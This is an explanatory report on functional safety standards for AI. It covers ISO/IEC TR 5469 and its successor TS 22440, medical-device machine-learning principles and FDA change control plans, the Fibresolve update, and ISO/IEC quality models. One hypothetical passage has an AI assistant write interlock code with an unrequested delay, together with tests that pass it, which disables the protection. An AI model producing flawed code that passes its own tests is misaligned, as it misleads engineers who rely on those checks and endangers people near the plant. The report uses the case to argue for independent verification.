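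The class depends on whether people can understand and check the model. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose belongs in Class I, and a learned model can too if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters. Deep neural networks are usually too complex for such analysis. A single component can also contain parts of different classes. For example, the C++ library that multiplies inputs by weights can be Class I, while the trained model that uses it is Class II or III.

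| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model also has to stay fixed after development, and it may keep learning in service only at level D.

An annex marks most of the techniques in IEC 61508's software part as applicable to AI, but its assessment is about Class I elements, such as the library. That scope limits the comparison with the Waterloo group's audit of ISO 26262, which looks far less encouraging. For the models themselves, the annex describes coding rules as very difficult to apply and formal proof as hardly possible for a whole application.

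To find out whether a model is in Class II, developers consider three stages: acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. For each stage they list the properties they need, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They turn each property into specific questions, look for methods to answer them, and set criteria for accepting the answers. They then argue that these criteria together fit a general test of acceptable risk, such as whether it is as low as reasonably practicable.

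### A network that stops a press

Suppose a camera watches a metal press, and a neural network stops the press when a hand enters the danger area. The network is part of the safety function and makes the decision, so its usage level is A1. It is in Class II if developers can find adequate methods for every property they need, and in Class III otherwise.

The closest worked example in TR 5469 is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to each point in the picture. Ordinary software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motors. TR 5469 places the network at level A1 and in Class II.

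It gives only part of the reasoning. For one property, verifiability, it lists questions such as what counts as a correct output and when the developers have tested enough. It answers them with headings such as "test plans" and performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and data sets, but sets no limits for any of them. The report then says developers would analyse the other properties in the same way, and puts the network in Class II. It therefore shows how to do the analysis but doesn't show that this network would pass.

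The robot's network has an advantage over a hand detector because engineers can independently measure the distance it estimates. Existing standards for safety sensors also allow developers to require that a certain number of measurement points return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces it. A hand detector, by contrast, needs a description of hands, including gloved ones and ones half hidden by a workpiece.

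The press designers could therefore make their task easier by training the network to measure distance and using ordinary code to stop the press for any object that comes too close. There is a stronger case for putting this design in Class II. But the press would also stop for a piece of metal in the danger area, so its owner would lose the benefit of distinguishing hands from other objects.

### A network behind an interlock

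In a second arrangement, a network sets a chemical reactor's heating and feed rate to get the most product, while a conventional interlock protects the vessel. According to ISA (2024), the automation engineers' society, such an interlock usually consists of sensors that measure the pressure, a safety controller that compares it with a limit, and a shutdown valve.

This is the easiest of the three arrangements to justify, because the engineers only have to show that the interlock will work whatever the network does, and that the network cannot change the interlock's limit or block its signal. They do not have to show that the network is right, and they can develop the interlock under IEC 61508 in the usual way because it contains no AI. The idea of guarding a complex component with a simpler one is much older than machine learning.

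The network's usage level is either C or D. If the network often pushes the pressure towards the limit, the interlock has to act more often, and TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes this "demand rate" as its example of level C. Otherwise, separate sensors and computers may put the network at level D.

A simple calculation shows why the demand rate matters:

rate of dangerous events = demands per year × probability that the interlock fails on demand

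If the interlock fails once in 200 demands and the old control system caused one demand every ten years, a dangerous event would occur on average once in 2,000 years. If the network causes one demand a year, a dangerous event would occur on average once in 200 years, although the interlock is as reliable as before. The engineers therefore have to limit the demand rate, for instance with ordinary code that rejects extreme commands, or build a better interlock. They also need to monitor the demand rate in service, since the original risk assessment assumed the lower rate.

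TR 5469 recommends this kind of arrangement for AI that developers cannot test adequately. They can change the design so that the AI no longer influences the risk, which effectively moves it to level C. But the scheme is inconsistent, because its table has no adequate methods for a Class III model at level C either. The scheme makes most sense if a limit on the network's commands counts as one of the additional methods that make Class II possible. Separation therefore does not solve the problem if the engineers cannot limit the network's effect on the interlock.

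The protection can also limit production. Suppose the vessel is safe up to 12 bar, the pressure can rise by 1 bar while the valve closes, and the sensors can be wrong by 0.2 bar. The interlock must then act at 10.8 bar or below. If the network finds that the reactor produces most at 11 bar, the company cannot run it at that pressure. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which leaves no reason to install the model.

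More sophisticated limits leave the network more freedom. Control engineers can use a *barrier function*, which calculates from the reactor's current state whether it can still stay within the safe region. At 10 bar, the network may then have more freedom if the pressure is falling than if it is rising. But engineers need a good model of the reactor to calculate this, and the limits are usually still cautious because they have to allow for the worst case. A network at level C also cannot keep learning in service, although its owner might want it to adapt as equipment ages.

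The arrangement also depends on a safe state and a simple way to recognise danger. Closing a valve may make a reactor safe, but cutting the engines does not make an aircraft in flight safe. Pressure sensors cannot detect a person in a warehouse, so the robot's designers put a neural network inside the safety function.

For cases with neither a conventional back-up nor known limits, Egawa and Mariani list a third option, in which several trained models do the same job and vote on the result. Developers can make the models more different by using separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. They still need evidence that the models do not make the same mistakes, which is harder to provide than evidence that a pressure switch works.

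### A tool that writes the interlock's code

In the third case, an engineer asks an AI assistant to write the interlock's code. The assistant is not used once the reactor is running, so this is level B. It is B1 because the finished interlock closes the valve without a human decision.

The assistant is a large network that developers cannot fully review under IEC 61508. But it produces ordinary code, which people can read, trace to requirements and test as rigorously as the interlock's integrity level requires. These checks are a good reason to put the assistant in Class II. TR 5469 mentions a similar route, in which an engineer extracts knowledge from a trained model and programs it as conventional software.

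The checks have to be independent of the assistant. Suppose the requirement is to close the valve as soon as the pressure reaches 10.8 bar, but the assistant writes code that waits ten seconds to rule out a false reading. If it also writes the tests from the same misunderstanding, the code will pass. The interlock would still work if the optimising network made a mistake, but this mistake disables the protection itself. The assistant is therefore harder to justify than the optimiser, even though it never controls the reactor.

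The draft railway amendment also addresses cloud-based tools that change over time. According to iTeh Standards, it advises developers to record the versions of any changing models and data a tool relies on, and to consider keeping local copies. Otherwise, an engineer modifying the interlock in ten years may not be able to reproduce the original team's process. The amendment presents this as guidance and adds no technical requirements.

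### From guidance to requirements

ISO and the IEC are developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440. A specification can set requirements, so an assessor can check whether a developer has met them. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples.

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. These requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions, so all three examples above are in scope. Part 1 also names AI tools that verify safety functions, which TR 5469's scope did not list. Developers will use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards, so a hand detector would still need an integrity level from IEC 61508 or a related standard.

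A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to the British standards body BSI. The functional safety experts come from the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, which should help keep the series consistent with that standard. The series will also consider how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The public descriptions do not cover failure limits for trained components or whether the usage levels and classes will become requirements.

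According to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. DIN started its project for Part 1 in February 2025 and lists only a planned document number.

IEC 61508 is still in its second edition. The catalogue entry for Part 5, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), marks that part as current. The committee is reviewing the table rows on AI fault correction and self-reconfiguring software for a future edition. Until a new edition appears, the advice against AI fault correction above SIL 1 still applies.

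### The missing acceptance criterion

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI but does not specify how good a trained component has to be. The certification company Nemko notes that it gives no numerical link between AI and safety integrity levels. For Class III, it offers no set of methods. The definition of Class II is also nearly circular, because a model qualifies if methods exist that reduce the risk enough, which is what the developer needs to establish. Two teams could therefore use the report to justify putting the same hand detector in different classes.

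Suppose a hand enters the press's danger area ten times an hour and every missed hand counts as a dangerous failure. To stay within the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the detector may miss at most one hand in ten million. Engineers normally apply such limits to random hardware failures, not to software, and TR 5469 does not settle whether assessors should apply them to a network's misses.

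The report's advice on statistical evaluation, which covers both Class II and Class III, gives a partial answer. Developers can calculate a statistical bound on the error rate from test data, as EASA also allows. They can include more of the rare but serious cases so that the tests reflect risk as well as frequency. The report acknowledges that this gives no hard upper limit on errors. Testers also have to correct for the added serious cases when they convert the result into a failure rate for normal operation.

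A stronger reply is that leaving Class III, the hardest class, empty is more honest than inventing a limit. The draft railway amendment lists four familiar problems, including incomplete training data and models that people cannot analyse, and its committee is not confident that existing techniques or those under development can solve them. If the committee is right, a number in the Class III column would imply knowledge that nobody has. Developers can also take the empty column as a signal to redesign the system, usually by moving the AI outside the safety function. This reply does not apply to Class II, where the report allows developers to go ahead but leaves them to set their own limits.

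Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, raises a different objection, that the report's description of an AI system does not fit adaptive control. In NASA's flight experiments with a modified F-15, a neural network altered the commands to the aircraft's controls so that the pilot could keep flying after damage. Ladkin argues that the network in such an aircraft issues commands itself, whereas the report describes a model that supplies knowledge when a separate algorithm queries it.

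The passages Ladkin quotes differ from the published text, which describes a model and its parameters but no separate querying algorithm. That description fits a network controller reasonably well, so this part of the objection is now much weaker. But some adaptive controllers keep learning in flight, and the scheme excludes such learning at every level where the AI can affect a safety function. Ladkin also leaves open how to express a trained component's accuracy as a risk, and calls this "the big question".

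Developers can make their own case before the committees agree on an answer. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, notes that UK regulators allow an argument from first principles where no established standard exists. It recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is high. For the press, the developers would have to use the risk to the operator to set a limit on how often the network may miss a hand, then show that the network meets it. If they cannot, they can fit a light curtain, which stops the press when anything interrupts its beams.

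## Medical devices: ten guiding principles and planned model changes

Software that reads medical scans often has no backup except a doctor, who may come to rely on it, whereas a light curtain can stop a press when the press's neural network fails. Medicine is also the sector where regulators have issued a list that they call principles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published ten principles in October 2021, the year of the survey that reported a lack of them. The text appears in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which brings national regulators together, revised the list in its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025).

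### The ten principles

| | Principle in 2021, shortened | Main change in 2025 | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts from several fields contribute throughout the device's life | Developers must also understand the intended use | Aim only |
| 2 | Developers follow good software engineering and security practices | Adds device design, traceability and reproducibility | Aim only, unless a standard defines "good" |
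| 3 | Study participants and data represent the intended patients | Adds location and medical condition, and covers monitoring data | Whether the mix of patients matches |
| 4 | Training data are independent of test data | Adds external validation in proportion to risk | Whether any patient is in both sets |
| 5 | Reference data rest on the best available methods | "Fit-for-purpose" replaces "best available" | Whether developers recorded their reasons |
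| 6 | The model's design suits the data and the intended use | Adds effects on subgroups of patients | Aim only |
| 7 | Developers focus on how well the human and the AI perform together | Adds overreliance, user error and foreseeable misuse | Aim only, though an assessor can ask for a study with users |
| 8 | Tests show performance in clinically relevant conditions | Little change | Whether a statistical test plan exists and covers the stated conditions |
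| 9 | Users receive clear, essential information | Adds risks, study methods and the timing of updates | Whether each listed item is on the label |
| 10 | Developers monitor released models and manage the risks of retraining | The amount of monitoring depends on risk | Whether the device can be monitored |

The fourth principle is the easiest to check, because an assessor can compare the patient records in the training and test sets. But developers are also expected to deal with "all potential sources of dependence", including the hospital and the equipment. Two sets with no patient in common may still come from the same scanner, and the principle does not specify how different the sources must be. The first principle is a rule about process, and none of the ten contains a number.

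*IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) calls the two versions "practically identical". This is fair for most of the list, but the 2025 version makes two important additions. The first is external validation, which means testing at hospitals that supplied no training data. This is a much harder test than holding back some patients from the same hospital. The second is overreliance, a hazard that testing the model alone cannot reveal. The 2025 version is weaker in one respect, because it asks for reference methods that are fit for purpose, and these may not be the best available.

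### What IEC 62304 covers

Unlike the York principles, neither version begins with hazards. Risk management gets only a phrase under the second principle, because device makers already have a separate standard for it, ISO 14971. For software they have IEC 62304, which dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, which may be no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. Manufacturers must plan the work, write requirements, design and test the software, control its versions and manage changes, and they must provide more detailed evidence for the higher classes.

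An assessor can therefore check "good software engineering" against IEC 62304. For a network that reads chest scans, the standard covers the program that loads the scan and runs the network, and it requires the manufacturer to record which version of the model it released. But it has no requirements specific to trained models, such as how many patients the training data need, who should label the scans or how to keep the test data separate. It does require manufacturers to evaluate feedback after release, but a slow loss of accuracy may not lead anyone to complain.

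The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which the regulators' forum IMDRF published in April, builds on IEC 62304 and fills in some of this. It describes eight steps, from planning to withdrawing the device from use, with separate steps for collecting data, building the model and evaluating it in real use. It advises manufacturers to consider first whether a rule-based program would do the job better, a check similar to the decision gate that Salay and Czarnecki proposed for cars. It also lists risks that may develop only over time, such as doctors tiring of checking the output or losing the skill to work without it.

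The draft is also meant to clear up confusion over the word "validation". Machine-learning engineers often use it for the stage when they tune a model, while device regulators use it for evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. A manufacturer that reports good "validation" results could mean either, and only the second is evidence of safety. IMDRF states that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance.

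### The predetermined change control plan

A US manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a model, even when newer data would improve it. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the law on medical devices, which lets the FDA authorise planned changes in advance. The agency explained what it expects in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

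- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass criteria fixed beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes might improve accuracy, add compatible scanners or adapt the device to a particular group of patients, but they have to stay within the device's intended use. If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

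One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its *sensitivity*, the share of unstable patients it detects, must not fall more than a set margin below that of the original device. The manufacturer collects data as the protocol describes, retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

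In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but has to make a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A manufacturer also has to make a new submission if it makes a planned change but departs from the protocol, for example by using a different method to decide the correct answers.

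Comparing each update with the original device prevents a gradual decline in performance. Suppose the original detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall to 82.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because its sensitivity would be 87%, three points lower. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest version.

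The FDA will also consider plans that let a device update itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much it may change. This is more permissive than the draft aviation standard, which excludes models that keep learning in service.

### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. It helps doctors make the diagnosis before resorting to a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan, and its developers describe the first update in Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

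Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the two networks' results, but uses only version 1 if the breathing measurement is missing.

The plan required version 2, like version 1, to have a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly rules out. The developers also had to show that neither figure had dropped by more than ten percentage points. They tested both versions on data from the same 300 patients, which they had kept out of the training data.

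| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but the gain is small. Judging from the percentages, the versions disagreed on about ten patients and version 2 was right about eight of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues claim only that version 2 preserves the earlier performance, with modest improvements. Among patients with nearly normal breathing capacity, each version found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

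The ten-point margin is generous for a system that starts at 41%, because a fall to 31% would mean finding about a quarter fewer patients than version 1 does. The choice of patients is a greater weakness. Using the same 300 patients for both versions makes the comparison precise, but their records date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two US hospitals or clinics. The test can therefore show that the update did not make Fibresolve worse for those patients, but not how well either version works on current patients and scanners. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how newer data will supplement or replace older data, and this test included no newer data.

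### Changes that nobody plans

Change control plans partly address the problem with system lifetimes raised in the 2021 survey, because each update triggers a new test against criteria that the regulator has already seen. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 paper, argues that a single approval does not suit models that evolve with new data. But Fibresolve stays the same between releases while its surroundings change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat different patients.

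A plan helps with this only if the manufacturer monitors how the device performs. In its guidance, the FDA suggests that a measured drift in the data could trigger retraining. It also asks how the manufacturer will detect worse results in particular groups of patients and track wrong diagnoses that do not count as adverse events. A missed case of lung disease may not be discovered for years, and by then nobody may connect it with the software. Cars are easier to monitor because they can at least record collisions.

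*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices from 2024 and found plans for model changes in only 28 of them (16.7%). Manufacturers of the other devices have to decide case by case whether a retrained model needs a new submission, and they may find it easier to leave an ageing model unchanged.

### How manufacturers test the devices

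Only 73 of the 168 summaries (43.5%) reported the sex of the patients in the data, and only 26 (15.5%) reported their race or ethnicity. Manufacturers may have had this information and left it out. But doctors need it to judge whether the data resemble their hospital's own patients, which the third and ninth principles are meant to let them do.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a larger group of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%), and 218 had no such study. For the other 180, the public documents did not make clear whether there was one.

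On the developers' own validation data, version 1 of Fibresolve had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 90%. On the 300 patients from the two other sites, these fell to 41% and 87%. Part of the drop in sensitivity came from poorer scans, since sensitivity was 55% on the thin-slice scans the system is intended for. The mix of patients probably also differed. A hospital that relied on the first figures would still have overestimated how many cases the system would find. One device cannot show how common such drops are, but it shows why the 2025 principles added external validation.

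### What recalls reveal

Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%) by August 2024. Half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. Ren and colleagues compared the recall rates of devices with and without clinical studies.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

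Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but much of the difference may have other causes. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices, missing information was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high. The 95% interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one.

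Hardware made a larger difference to recall rates. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone. The reported problems included electrical and mechanical ones, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with a trained model.

Problems with how people used the device were the most common kind, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Ren and colleagues conclude that such problems triggered recalls most often, but their data show only that the problems were reported, not that they led to the recalls. The finding still supports the seventh principle, because a test of the model alone would not detect that a doctor misunderstands its output.

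Recalls are a poor measure of safety. Someone has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall a device, so a device that nobody checks may have a clean record. Ren and colleagues searched a US adverse-event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report for 826 of the 903 devices. Some of those devices are probably safe, but the search results don't show which. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which used the same 903 devices, only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had published its design, and only one gave results by sex.

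### Approval by likeness

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A new type of device with no predicate, such as Fibresolve, goes through the De Novo route and needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The August 2026 article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* objects that gaps in evidence carry over from one device to the next under 510(k). If the first device had weak clinical evidence, a second can enter the market by resembling it, and a third by resembling the second.

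This objection is logically sound, and the problem it describes would have an effect like that of comparing each update only with the one before. The count of three devices is weaker evidence, because trials of patient outcomes are a demanding standard for software that, for instance, only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans. Recalls are not conclusive either, because most devices on the market, like most recalled devices, came through 510(k).

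US law does stop unreviewed updates from weakening the chain of predicates. Under section 515C, a manufacturer that uses a device with a change control plan as its predicate must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not with a version later updated under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. The rule doesn't help if the evidence for the original version was weak.

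Critics also object that the guiding principles are not binding, though the regulators have never claimed that they are. The 2021 text describes the principles as a foundation for good practice and identifies areas where standards bodies could do further work, and the 2025 version calls them "a call to action". The FDA's guidance on change control plans is not binding either, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

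An authorised plan, however, binds the manufacturer. The FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device across state lines is illegal and can lead to seizure or a court order. A manufacturer whose protocol requires separate test data therefore makes the fourth principle an enforceable duty for that device. Fibresolve's plan did this by forbidding any patient from appearing in both the training and test data. Such plans answer the critics better than the principles do, but only some devices have them, and the manufacturer proposes the criteria.

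### Where the rules stand

The FDA published draft guidance on the whole lifecycle of AI devices in January 2025 but has not yet finalised it. According to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, this guidance and a first draft on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. In August, the agency had already issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The insurer Medmarc reported in September, in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, that the IMDRF had published guidance on predetermined change control plans for software.

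These plans assume that the manufacturer decides when the model changes, which may not hold for generative AI. The 2025 principles note that manufacturers may build devices on general-purpose models they did not develop, and the 2026 draft framework lists changes to such a model as a risk to the device's performance. If a provider replaces the model without warning, the manufacturer cannot test the new version before patients encounter it. To keep control, the manufacturer would need either its own copy of the model or a contract that fixes the version.

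## Software quality models and the EU AI Act

The medical regulators' principles describe how developers should work, whereas a quality model is a standard list of properties for judging the software itself. The 2021 survey reported a lack of principles for the quality of safety, which may have meant that quality models handled safety poorly. If so, the criticism was fair, because the main international quality model did not then include safety.

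### How a quality model works

ISO/IEC 25010, part of the ISO/IEC 25000 series (also known as SQuaRE), divides quality into broad characteristics, such as reliability, and these into sub-characteristics, such as fault tolerance. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, provides formulas, called measures, that turn counts into scores. For example, the mean time between failures is the operating time divided by the number of failures.

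Developers and buyers can use the list to check that their requirements leave nothing out. They then choose measures and set their own pass marks. One measure of correctness, which Kuwajima and colleagues use as an example, is:

X = 1 − A ÷ B

Here *A* is the number of functions that give wrong results and *B* is the number considered. A billing program with 200 functions, four of them wrong, scores 0.98.

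The series also separates *product quality*, which concerns the software and the computer it runs on, from *quality in use*, which concerns what happens when particular people use the product for a particular purpose.

### Where safety appears in ISO/IEC 25010

The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 had eight product characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. As IRIT's *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010* shows, safety appeared only under quality in use, as "health and safety risk mitigation", a part of "freedom from risk". That placement is reasonable because whether software hurts anyone depends on where and how people use it. But a team that checked its design only against the product characteristics would have found no reminder to consider safety.

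The 2023 edition made safety the ninth product characteristic. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16443 : 2024* (2024) reproduces its text, which divides safety into five sub-characteristics.

| Sub-characteristic | What the product can do | Example in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | Stay within safe limits when it meets a hazard | A radiology device limits its radiation whatever the operator enters |
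| Risk identification | Recognise events that could lead to unacceptable risk | None |
| Fail safe | Go into a safe state after a failure | Traffic lights blink red in all directions |
| Hazard warning | Warn of a risk early enough for a response | A pedestrian light shows the seconds remaining |
| Safe integration | Stay safe when combined with other components | None |

Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency brake in its test car would have been a good example of poor safe integration.

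The standard defines safety as a product's capability to avoid endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A note adds that other safety standards define it as freedom from unacceptable risk. The risk-based definition requires someone to estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, while a developer can list a product's capabilities without doing either. The standard acknowledges that in a complex system it is often very difficult to tell which behaviour is safer, and refers engineers to functional safety and hazard analysis.

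Quality in use now has its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019:2023*, the standard keeps freedom from risk as one of three main characteristics.

### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI

ISO/IEC (2023) extended the quality model to AI systems in ISO/IEC 25059, published in June 2023. The document cites the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 by date, which means that only that edition applies. The new edition came out later the same year. The current quality model for AI therefore has no safety characteristic of its own, and refers readers to TR 5469 for functional safety. It adds five sub-characteristics to product quality:

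- *Robustness* is how well the system keeps giving correct results under any circumstances, including unfamiliar or hostile inputs.
- *Transparency* is how well appropriate information about the system reaches the people who need it.
- *User controllability* is how well a user can intervene in time.
- *Intervenability* is how well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.
- *Functional adaptability* is how well the system learns from data or from its earlier actions.

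ISO/IEC 25059 also amends the description of correctness, because people expect a certain error rate from machine learning.

Several of these qualities need more work before they are useful for safety. No trained model gives correct results under all circumstances, so developers have to specify the operating conditions before they can measure robustness. Intervenability is the most closely related to safety, since it involves moving the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. But the Tempe crash happened even though the operator could have taken the wheel at any time. Adaptability can even be a drawback in a component, since the draft aviation standard and TR 5469 both limit learning in service.

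The draft second edition in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* builds on the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, so it includes safety and its five sub-characteristics. The committee placed intervenability under security and changed none of the five safety sub-characteristics for AI. This leaves a gap in one of them, "fail safe", which describes what a product does after a failure. A detector that misses a person usually gives no sign of the failure, so nothing triggers the move to a safe state.

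Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and iTeh Standards lists July 2027 as the date for European publication. The new ISO/IEC 25023, which contains the matching measures, is also still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2026), so developers can already name the five parts of safety but have no finished international formulas for scoring them.

### Kuwajima and colleagues' search for gaps

In 2019, Kuwajima and colleagues looked for places where the ISO/IEC 25000 series stops working for machine learning. They checked each of the 366 counts used in its formulas against four traits of trained models. They found that in 20 of the 1,464 combinations, people could no longer make the count or rely on it.

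| Trait of the model | Counts affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No full specification of requirements | 8 | Situations in which the product has to work |
| Lack of robustness | 7 | Failures during a test period |
| Difficult to interpret | 3 | Functions that help to find the cause of a fault |
| No design specification | 2 | Components installed as backups |

The table includes the last example because two detectors with the same weakness do not back each other up, and developers may not know the detectors' weaknesses.

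The 20 are only 1.4% of the 1,464, but they include the counts of wrong functions and failures, on which any judgement of a detector depends. If an emergency-braking system has ten functions and one of them, detecting pedestrians, fails for people in wheelchairs, its correctness score is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. If the developers instead count 20 types of pedestrian as separate functions, the system has 29 functions, one of them wrong, and the score rises to 0.97, even though the software is the same and just as dangerous to wheelchair users.

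Kuwajima and colleagues found no problems among the 21 counts for freedom from risk, but this result is probably too favourable. People can count injuries whatever technology caused them, but rare injuries may not occur during a limited test. Kuwajima and colleagues considered failure counts unreliable for the same reason, and injuries are usually rarer than failures.

They also noticed that the series' data quality model covers data inside a product, such as customers' addresses, but not the data developers use to train and test a model. ISO and the IEC have since been extending it for AI in a separate series, ISO/IEC 5259.

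As new measures, they suggested counting how many functions have operating conditions that are justified in a structured argument, like the one in a safety case, and how many of the argument's end points have sample data. Both are easy to count, but one picture of a wheelchair user might then count as much as a thousand. For rare cases, they proposed measuring the effort spent finding them and how many turn up in a given time. They left most of this to future research.

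They also suggest setting separate performance requirements for each condition, so that a good average can't hide poor results in the dark. In their illustration, a detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day but only 85% at night, because more people are about in the daytime. But a hazard analysis might well reverse the two figures, since a human driver is less able to make up for the detector's mistakes at night.

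### Thirteen papers on inadequate quality models

Researchers were still dissatisfied with quality models seven years later. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers. They were selected from 3,628 records, found by searching five databases for work published between January 2020 and January 2026, and from the references and citations of papers already selected. In 13 of the 33, about 40%, the main complaint was that existing quality models are inadequate. The papers criticise ISO/IEC 25059 for having too few AI-specific characteristics, no metrics or thresholds, no test methods, and gaps in its coverage of the AI Act.

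Some researchers responded by adding to the list. Ramos and colleagues added a characteristic called "humanity" and more than 30 attributes to the product model. Kelly and colleagues (a different Kelly from the York researcher) extended the model for safety-critical systems, with three new characteristics and 35 attributes related to safety and data quality. A longer list may remind developers of something they had forgotten, but it does not specify how good a detector has to be. Guo and colleagues came closer to what developers lack by working on measures and test methods for the AI-specific attributes.

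Hamdani and colleagues conclude that research on quality models remains largely conceptual. They classify about half of the 13 papers as relying on conceptual analysis or a proof of concept. At least four used case studies, but Hamdani and colleagues report that such studies mostly took place in simulated settings. Only two of the 33 papers offered an assessment tool, a category that included checklists.

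The 40% figure partly reflects the search terms, which included "quality model" and "quality assessment" but not "safety", and so would tend to find papers about quality models. The study also covered only software engineering. It is good evidence that researchers find the quality standards hard to apply to AI, but it has little bearing on whether safety principles exist elsewhere.

### Why quality and safety differ

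Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 X-ray images a year and uses a trained model to set the dose for each patient. Model A never crashes and sets the right dose 99.9% of the time, so it makes 50 errors a year. One in ten of these errors is a severe overdose, and nothing else limits the beam, so five patients a year receive one.

Model B is right only 90% of the time and makes 5,000 errors a year. One in ten of those errors would be a severe overdose, but a simple circuit cuts off the beam at a safe limit, like the radiation limiter in ISO/IEC 25010. The circuit has to stop 500 overdoses a year. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, one patient receives a severe overdose every two years.

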